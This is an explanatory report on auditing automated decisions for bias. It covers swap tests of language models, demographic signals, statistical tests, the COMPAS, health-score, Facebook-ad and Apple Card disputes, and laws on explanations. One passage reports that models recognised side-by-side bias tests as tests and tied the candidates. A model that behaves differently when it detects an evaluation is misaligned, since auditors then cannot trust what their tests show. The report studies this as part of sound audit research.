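| No career break, accepted | 40 | 90 |
| Rejection rate | 60% | 10% |
| Decisions that change when the stated sex changes | 0 | 0 |

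Changing an applicant's sex never changes the model's decision, so the swap score for sex is zero however many applications the auditor tries. The model therefore doesn't discriminate directly, but it may discriminate indirectly, because a rule that doesn't use sex excludes far more women than men. Women's acceptance rate is less than half of men's. A swap score of zero is evidence against direct discrimination through the signals that the auditor changed, but it doesn't rule out indirect discrimination.

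The gap isn't proof of unlawful discrimination either. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) summarises the US doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Deciding whether a career break is a good enough indicator of someone's ability to do the job requires evidence about the job, which querying the model cannot provide.

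Measuring the gap also requires data on the applicants. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines the disparity between groups as a joint property of the model and the population. If only 10 of the 100 women had taken a break, the same model would reject men and women at the same rate. An auditor with black-box access could find the rule by adding and removing career breaks, but would need real applications, or other data on careers, to learn that it mainly affects women.

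### What a name signals

A swap test can also detect a real effect that researchers then attribute to the wrong trait. A first name can suggest a person's class, age or nationality as well as race, so when replacing one name with another changes the output, the test shows that the name had an effect but not which of its associations caused it.

The method comes from field experiments on employers. As Gao and colleagues recount, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and the résumés with White names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate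 in that experiment by 2.1 percentage points. It also cites research showing that names convey education, income and citizenship.

*A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) offers some evidence that employers were responding to race. It analyses 76 first names used in such an experiment and finds that race and sex account for nearly all the variation in contact rates. Within each group defined by race and sex, the names differed no more than chance would produce. If employers had been reacting to the class associations of each name, some Black names should have done better than others. But employers may still have associated all the distinctively Black names with low income to a similar degree. Names also isolate race less well for some groups than for others. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of hiring, lending and medical tests for language models, warns that its Hispanic names do not isolate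 race.

Adding more signals of a group to a résumé makes the group easier to recognise, but it also makes the group's effect harder to separate from the effects of whatever else those signals convey. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They varied the name, title and pronouns, as well as descriptions such as "people manager" for women and "technical lead" for men. Five language models, each in two recruiter roles, estimated a salary. The average was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1.0 and 2.8 per cent.

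They then recombined the parts of 300 of the résumés, pairing some male names with the female descriptions and some female names with the male ones. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of four models in one role and one of four in the other, and where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. An auditor who had run only the original comparison would have attributed the gap to the applicant's sex, when it came largely from different job descriptions. The title "Mrs" also indicates marriage, but this mattered only for GPT-3.5.

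The result of a bias test also depends on which versions are compared. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. Some models gave a résumé a lower score when it had a name, whether male or female, and others gave it a higher score. Swapping one name for another would miss an effect that both names share.

### Dialect, names and stated race

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed that the same model can respond differently to a group depending on how the text signals it. Keita and colleagues report that the language models in the study suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Vohra and Ravikiran add that the models responded more favorably when the text stated the person's race outright. An audit that only stated the race would therefore have missed the bias against the dialect. The models are now several generations old,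 but later work has found similar inconsistencies in newer ones.

Hofmann also co-wrote the largest follow-up, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, signalling the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversations with real users or a plain statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave significant but opposite results for which race the model favoured. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the bias in 32 per cent of cases.

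The type of signal used to indicate a user's race affected the model's answers more than the race it indicated. Across requests, the changes in the answers had a correlation of 0.98 between signals of the same type for Black and White users. The correlation between different types of signal for the same race averaged only 0.66.

Part of the reason is that models often don't connect the signal with the group. Asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 answered "Black" in 99 per cent of cases when the text stated that the user was Black. When the text used a distinctively Black name instead, they did so in 5 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the list of names. If swapping names doesn't change a model's output, the model may therefore just not have registered the name as a sign of race, and it might have treated a more obvious sign differently.

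OLMo 2, the other small model, showed the reverse pattern. It never guessed that a user who wrote in African American English was Black, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than any other model's did. The dialect also changed the grammar and reading level of the request, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. People who write in the dialect still get worse or better advice, whatever the cause. But "the model treats Black users differently" would be a poor description of how the difference arose, and instructing the model to ignore race might not remove it.

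### Swap audits of language models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real job advertisements, asking each for a one-word decision. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names.

| Difference in callbacks, percentage points | White minus Black names | Male minus female names |
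|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

Among the later models, the largest race effect was 3.0 points in favour of Black names (Llama 3.1 8B), and the largest gender effect was 5.8 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suspect that training after 2023 caused it. They tested only one model from before the change and one prompt.

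Their counts also show that an average can hide many individual decisions that depended on the name. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decision changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of the total. A net gap of 3.0 points implies that about 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so most of them cancelled out in the score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which varied only the applicant's name, also warns that language models' summaries of résumés can destabilise hiring decisions because their evaluative wording changes with the name.

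Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable effect of names in five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested hiring, lending and the ranking of emergency patients, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White names and those of other groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, including a 0.047-point advantage for Black names on the five-point hiring scale. Being listed first moved a candidate up by about a tenth of a position, an effect at least comparable to that of any name.

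A test that finds no bias rules out only effects large enough for it to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the rankings and recovered the larger ones, but could not reliably detect the smallest. An earlier study had reported a penalty in charitable aid. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty that large in hiring rankings, but not in lending or emergency care. Auditors can also mistake noise for bias. *AgentFairBench* notes that the spread across several groups needs a correction before an auditor compares it with the gap between two, because the highest and lowest of many noisy averages lie further apart by chance.

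The models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them to rank identical applications under four names, the models tied the candidates every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they usually described a test for fairness or bias. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. But because of these ties, side-by-side comparisons of identical applications give no information about how the models would rank real candidates. When the researchers mixed stronger and weaker applications, the models stopped tying them and rarely identified the request as a test.

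Changing the prompt can have a large effect on the results or almost none. Rewording the instructions made no difference to Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results. Karvonen and Marks used the same kind of swap to measure how well editing a model's internal activations removed the resulting gaps, and adding information about the employer changed their results. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, telling Llama 3.1 8B to disregard the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusal rates from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points. A reminder of the law against discrimination raised another model's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

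The mortgage gaps were much larger than those in the other lending test, but the two audits differ in too many ways to tell why. Agarwal and colleagues used small open models and stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a number, while Vohra and Ravikiran used newer, larger models and changed only a name. The mortgage applications also contained no credit score or savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would have with complete applications. Small differences in neighbourhood income may also have contributed.

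Results from one country or occupation may not carry over to another. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 versions of each résumé, all with Indian names, and found no overall difference in scores, although particular combinations of model and job may still show one. It recommends testing the chosen model and decision rule together for the specific job.

### Audits of single decisions

A rejected applicant wants to know whether bias affected their own decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes running a swap test on every decision. The auditor sorts the model's inputs into legitimate qualifications and protected features, which include close proxies. For each applicant, the auditor sets the protected features to the values of the advantaged group, leaves the qualifications unchanged, and queries the model again. If the decision changes,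 the method flags it.

Every flag is sound in that the auditor has two queries that differ only in the protected features and led to different decisions. But the audit is incomplete because it tests only the features on the auditor's list. In the career-break example, if the list contains only sex, the audit flags nobody. If it also contains career breaks, the audit flags all 70 rejections, including those of the ten men. The model is the same in both audits, so the result depends on whether the auditor considers a career break a proxy or a qualification.

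Barach tested the method on a model trained to predict high incomes from US census data. Women's rate of favourable decisions was 0.08 times men's. Correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio to 0.45, well below the US warning threshold of 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to qualifications such as education and working hours, which are correlated with sex.

The exact figures are doubtful. The method flagged 8.0 per cent of decisions, but only 0.9 per cent were rejections that would have become acceptances. The other 7.1 per cent were acceptances that would have become rejections, which is odd if the change gave everyone the advantaged values. The baseline may have differed from the one described. Whatever the correct figures are, the method is incomplete because it tests only the listed features.

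The same experiment gives a reason not to use feature attributions to decide which cases to review. Barach's earlier design gave each decision a bias score equal to the protected features' share of the total attribution. This score rated 0.27 at identifying the decisions that changed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. An applicant far below the threshold may have a large protected share and still be rejected if the protected attribute is changed, while a small contribution can decide the outcome for someone near the threshold.

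### Statistical tests on recorded decisions

An auditor who cannot query the model may still have records of its past decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents Condor, a method that tests whether a ranking depends on a protected attribute among people with the same task-relevant features.

1. Measure how similar each pair of people is in their task-relevant features, in their protected attributes and in their ranks.
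2. Remove from the similarities in protected attributes and ranks whatever the task-relevant features predict.
3. Measure the association that remains, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Replace the protected attributes with random ones generated from the task-relevant features alone, and repeat the calculation many times. If few of the replacements give a score as high as the real data, the remaining association is unlikely to be chance.

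Ferrara combines this with an ordinary test of whether the ranking and the protected attribute are related at all.

| | No association among people with the same features | Association remains among people with the same features |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking unrelated to the attribute overall** | No influence | Impossible under the assumptions |
| **Ranking related to the attribute overall** | Indirect influence | Direct influence |

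Ferrara derives the table from three causal assumptions: the task-relevant features affect the ranking, the ranking doesn't affect those features, and nothing causes the protected attribute. The derivation also requires that the ranking system had no information beyond the recorded features and the protected attribute, which is a hard condition to meet. If the hiring model's records include career breaks, Condor should correctly classify the influence of sex as indirect. But if the auditor's copy of the records omits them, women will rank lower than men with the same recorded features, and the same model will appear to discriminate directly.

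The opposite mistake can happen when the recorded features completely reveal the protected attribute. People with the same features then all have the same value of the attribute, so Condor finds nothing even if the model uses the attribute. The lender whose past applicants all had both flags or neither has the same problem, and only invented applications can solve it.

Condor can also miss the influence of protected attributes. Ferrara built rankings from real COMPAS features by mixing a score based on legitimate features with one based on protected attributes. Condor reported no influence when the protected score had less than half the weight. Ferrara counts this as correct, but any weight above zero means the ranking used the protected attributes, even if their effect was small. When the "protected attribute" was random noise, Condor avoided false alarms, but two of the three rival methods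 did not.

The case that Ferrara calls impossible can occur if two effects cancel out. Suppose a model deducts one point for a career break and adds half a point for being a woman. If 60 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have had breaks, the average score is the same for both sexes, although sex directly affects every woman's score. Yu and colleagues looked for such cases in 60,884 artificial résumés based on US population statistics. They split the effect of race or sex into three parts: one that acts through qualifications, one that acts through proxies such as name and address, and one that acts through neither. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, the direct and indirect effects were both significant but roughly cancelled out, leaving no clear overall gap.

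Yu and colleagues' method shares Condor's difficulty with missing information. It found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé never mentioned race or sex and had no photograph. A model cannot respond to a trait its input doesn't convey, so these effects must have come through some part of the résumé that the analysis missed, or from errors in the estimates. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the method on models with a known bias.

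### Whether race or sex is a separable input

Swap tests and causal diagrams both treat race or sex as something that can change while the rest of a person stays the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject this assumption. They argue that race and sex are social categories made up partly of the circumstances that go with belonging to them, not separate traits that merely cause those circumstances. Holding all those circumstances fixed doesn't isolate race or sex, because it removes much of what makes the category socially important. An auditor who chooses what to hold fixed therefore takes a position on what the category consists of and which differences in treatment are wrong.

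In the career-break model, if the auditor changes a woman's recorded sex but keeps her employment history, the decision does not change. If the auditor also replaces her history with one drawn at random from the men's, her chance of rejection falls from 60 to 10 per cent on average. Someone who regards interrupted careers as part of women's position in the labour market could defend the second comparison as the right way to test the effect of sex, and further queries to the model cannot settle which comparison is right.

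One reply is that a swap test only needs to change words in a document and measure how the model responds, without changing anyone's race or sex. Tonneau and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that apparent race and gender effects are better understood as responses to specific signals. They recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting each result separately. An auditor can report, for example, that replacing one list of names with another lowered callbacks by two percentage points, and that result doesn't depend on any theory of what race is.

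On this reply, the measurement stands but supports a narrower claim. Calling the result racial discrimination requires a further argument that the names function as signs of race, for the model or for the people it judges, and that the difference in treatment has no adequate justification. A name swap cannot support a case for discrimination against the career-break model, because the names have no effect. That case has to rest on how many women have had breaks and on whether the job requires an unbroken career.

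## Disputed audits of deployed systems and explanations required by law

The career-break model is invented, so anyone can read its rule, but outsiders who audit a deployed system usually see only its decisions. In four well-known disputes, over bail, health care, advertising and credit, people noticed a difference between groups and then had to work out its cause. How firmly they could establish the cause depended on what they could learn beyond the decisions themselves.

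### COMPAS and the effect of age

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It turns a questionnaire and criminal records into a score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the calculation secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how its reporters matched pretrial scores with criminal records and looked for new arrests within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk". The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

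| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected this on the basis of a different definition of fairness. The last row shows why the definition matters, since a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. The rows are linked by arithmetic. If $p$ is the share of a group with a new arrest, $q$ is the share of its higher-risk members with a new arrest, and $t$ is the share of its members with a new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk, then

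$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-q}{q}\times t.$$

This gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. Even if $q$ and $t$ were the same for both groups, the group with more new arrests would have more false alarms. The gap in false alarms is real, but it doesn't show what in the tool produced it.

ProPublica tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression that predicted a higher risk score from race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. It reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants who matched them on the other variables to get a higher score. That figure applies to the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest. The coefficients imply an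 18 per cent chance of a higher score if he is white and 26 per cent if he is Black.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, objected to how ProPublica's regression handled age. It sorted defendants into three bands, under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, and the bands hide age differences within them. Suppose a tool gives high scores only to people under 30. If half of the Black defendants in the middle band are under 30, but only a quarter of the white ones, the regression will find that Black defendants in that band are twice as likely to have a high score, even though the score depends only on age.

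To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the raw score, which COMPAS converts to a scale from 1 to 10, as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and several groups of questions. At any age, the lowest score should belong to someone just arrested for the first time who gave the least risky answers to everything else. These scores would lie on a straight line if the guide's formula were complete, but they formed a curve that fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. On this estimate, a 25-year-old scores almost 0.9 raw points more than a 45-year-old with the same answers, and ProPublica's regression treated the two as the same age.

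They then subtracted the curve from everyone's score and tested whether race helped predict the remainder. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2 or 3 per cent. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This shows that ProPublica's regression cannot establish an effect of race, but it doesn't rule one out. In the researchers' linear model, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562 points when race was added. If race splits the defendants into two groups of similar size, a gap of about 0.2 points between otherwise similar people would produce that improvement. Among young defendants, a difference of about four years in age has the same effect on the score. The gap could come from answers to the questions on work, education and drug use, which the researchers didn't have. COMPAS doesn't ask for a defendant's race, so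 any effect would have to come through answers like these.

Settling the dispute over age also would not change how many false alarms COMPAS produces. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Someone who accepts their account still has to decide whether courts should hold youth against a defendant.

Both sides made mistakes about what they were auditing, and outsiders could correct only the mistakes they had the information to check. Rudin and colleagues wrote in the first version of their critique, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version corrected this to the three bands. Anyone could check this because ProPublica had released its data and code, but nobody outside Northpointe could check COMPAS in the same way. Their reply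 to commentators, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), quotes Northpointe's response that the formula in its guide was "clearly informal" and left out transformations of the variables. They take this to mean that the company may have transformed age. Northpointe also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link with criminal history, which they had previously called weak, became somewhat clearer.

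*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, another response to ProPublica, concluded that the report used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. Access to the formula would resolve much of the dispute, because anyone could then change one answer and recalculate the score. According to ProPublica, Northpointe shared the basics of the formula, including that it considers education and employment, but not the calculations. Even the full formula would not show whether new arrests are a fair measure of new crimes, or how the answers differ by race, since that requires the completed questionnaires. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrests perfectly will overstate their risk of offending.

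### The health-care score and its prediction target

US health systems use scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, and could compare what the model predicted with what its users cared about. They examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

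Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. The model's inputs excluded race, so the natural guess that it directly marked patients down for being Black is wrong. The inputs came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs.

The researchers also knew that the developer had trained the model to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The scores predicted those costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, costs were \$5,147 for Black patients and \$4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were \$35,541 and \$34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, costs were \$1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients. The model correctly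 predicted these lower costs, and the hospital took the lower scores to mean that Black patients needed less care.

The fault lay in using predicted cost as a measure of need. Feature attribution could not have identified this, because the prediction target isn't a feature. An explanation that a patient's score was based on past costs and diagnoses might be perfectly faithful to the model without revealing the fault. Finding it required records of both costs and illness.

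Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This shows the size of the disparity, not what a better model would achieve. To estimate the latter, they trained new models on the hospital's own data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5 per cent.

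Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 29.2 per cent.

People who see doctors less often may have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the count of chronic conditions may understate how sick they are. But blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that Black patients were less healthy at the same score. The records could not establish why their care cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and time off work, as well as distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

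Later work treats the role of the target as established and examines its consequences. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same score to examine how the choice of input features matters when the target is a poor proxy for need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the tool AEquity could identify the less biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients. The tool needs each patient's race and a value for every candidate target, which an auditor cannot get by querying the model.

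### Separating an ad platform from its advertisers

A job advertisement on Facebook can reach mostly men for several reasons. The advertiser may have asked for men, other advertisers may have outbid it to reach women, women may have ignored the first few showings, or Facebook may have predicted that women would not be interested. The US housing department sued the company in 2019, and the company replied that the department had no evidence that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. In separate litigation, Facebook had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where and how their ads appeared.

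Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested these explanations by buying more than \$8,500 worth of ads. They had the same access to Facebook's system as any customer. They ruled out the advertiser's choices by giving the ads in each comparison the same target audience.

Competition from other advertisers affected who saw an ad. The researchers ran one ad with daily budgets from \$1 to \$50 and changed nothing else. The audience was more than 55 per cent men at very low budgets and less than 45 per cent at high ones, which fits the theory that women are more expensive to reach. In their other experiments, they therefore kept the budget and bidding strategy the same and ran the ads at the same time, so that all the ads faced the same competitors and any remaining difference in audience had to come from the ads' content.

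To separate Facebook's predictions from its users' reactions, researchers took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98 per cent transparent. People saw a white square, but a computer could still read the image. Among all US users, the invisible pictures meant to appeal to men reached an audience that was about 60 per cent men, and those meant to appeal to women reached one that was about 45 per cent men. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen the audience accordingly. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although the rates at which each sex clicked had not changed significantly.

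The same thing happened with ads for real job listings. Ads for lumber work reached an audience that was over 90 per cent male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent female. Facebook reports viewers' sex but not their race, so Ali and colleagues used public voter records from North Carolina, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. Facebook reports the region where each ad appears, so they could infer viewers' race from their region. By this measure, lumber ads reached an audience that was more than 70 per cent white, and janitor ads reached an audience that was more than 75 per cent Black.

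The racial figures for the job ads are less reliable than the figures for sex. All the job ads used a single arrangement of regions, so a regional difference in demand for lumber work would look like a racial difference. The researchers removed this problem for housing ads by running each ad a second time with the regions reversed. The estimated white share of the audience still ranged from 27 per cent for luxury rentals to 49 per cent for cheap houses to buy.

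This is strong evidence from black-box access that an ad's content changes who sees it, and that Facebook's own predictions play a part. It doesn't show how Facebook made those predictions. The system might have used a person's recorded sex, or the pages they had liked and the ads they had clicked. The transparent pictures rule out reactions to those particular ads as the cause, but not what men and women had clicked on before. To tell these possibilities apart, an auditor would need the system's features and training data. Ali and colleagues also limit their findings to their own ads. Measuring the effect on job ads in general would require delivery figures for other companies' ads, which Facebook did not provide.

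### Apple Card and the comparison of spouses

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share property. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap. Both cases looked like natural swap tests, since the spouses had the same money but differed in sex. The entrepreneur blamed sex discrimination and a "black box" algorithm, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference to him.

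The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the Apple Card's lender. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, direct or indirect. The department had the bank's policies, several thousand pages of records and data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Its regression analysis found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

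The regulator also explained that the spouses were a poor comparison because couples who shared bank accounts typically had different credit scores. Only one might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other only one. The bank identified the factors behind its decision for everyone who had complained to the department, and these appeared consistent with its credit policy. The women in the two publicised cases had already received limits equal to their husbands' within days of the complaints, but that concession doesn't explain why the original limits differed.

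The finding addresses the accusation that the bank treated a woman worse than a man with the same credit file, but it is less informative about whether women as a group received worse terms. If women are less often named on mortgages, a lender that rewards mortgage history will give them lower limits, and comparing people with equivalent histories will show no gap. The career-break model has the same structure. The report acknowledges that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when a lender follows the law.

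Outsiders can't check the regression because the report doesn't list the characteristics it controlled for or give the size of any remaining difference. It also omits average credit limits and approval rates for women and men. With this information, readers could tell whether credit histories explain any gap and debate whether each characteristic was a fair basis for lending. The public has only the regulator's conclusion, though it rests on far better information than the complaints did.

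### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Many of the Apple Card complaints were about low limits rather than refusals. The department noted that the law required lenders to give reasons only when they denied credit, so a customer who accepted a low limit had no right to know why it was low.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

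The rule therefore concerns whether an input affected the output. The lender doesn't have to show the applicant that the factor causes people to default. A list of reasons for one refusal also cannot show whether a group fared worse, but the lender's separate duty not to discriminate covers that.

To name the principal reasons, a lender has to divide responsibility among features, and the result depends on a baseline, as in SHAP. The commentary allows more than one baseline. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The following invented example uses a pass mark of 100.

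| | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 52 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 48 | 55 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 125 |

The applicant is 2 points short on payment record and 8 short on length of history compared with people who just passed, so length of history is the main reason. Compared with everyone, the applicant is 20 points short on payment record and 15 short on length of history, which makes payment record the main reason. With only two factors, the lender could list both. A real scorecard has many more, and according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a factor is listed at all.

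### European rights to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

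The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

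The suggested form of explanation is close to a counterfactual and, like the US rule, concerns how inputs affect the output. A company that expects a challenge can therefore choose a true counterfactual that gives the customer few grounds for dispute. The procedure for trade secrets offers some protection, because an authority that sees the underlying information can check whether the company's account is true and complete enough.

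Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers both fully automated decisions and those a person makes with the help of an AI system. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to a clear explanation from the organisation that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this article to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

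The model alone cannot supply all of the explanation that Article 86 requires. If a recruiter rejects a candidate after seeing a low score, the system's role depends on how much weight the recruiter gave the score. Querying the model can show what lowered the score, but not whether the recruiter would have rejected the candidate anyway. To find out, an organisation would have to compare its staff's decisions with and without the score, or at least record their reasons before they saw it.

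### New York City's hiring audits

New York City takes a different approach with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that relies substantially on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it within the year before use, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

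$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

The career-break model accepts 40 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, so the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.44. The audit would expose this disparity but not its cause, and the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach. A rejected candidate would learn that the tool selects women at a lower rate, but not that a career break was the reason.

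Comparing selection rates can also identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold, so White patients were selected at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. An auditor who calculated nothing else would have reported White patients as the disadvantaged group. To detect the disparity against Black patients, the auditor also needs to know how ill the patients were.

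| Rule | Who receives the information | Causal question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | The refused applicant | Which inputs affected the score |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The person, on request | How their data affected the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | What affected the decision, including the system's role in it |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The public | Whether outcomes differ between groups, but not why |

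None of the four requires anyone to show that a feature causes the real-world outcome, such as missed payments or poor job performance.

### When the stated reason is wrong

An applicant who receives a wrong reason may contest the wrong thing. Suppose the credit bureau left out an old account held by the refused applicant with 90 points, which lowered the total by 10 points. Correcting the record would raise the total to 100 and reverse the decision. If the notice lists length of credit history, the applicant has a reason to look for the missing account. If it lists only the payment record, the applicant checks the payments, finds them accurate and gives up.

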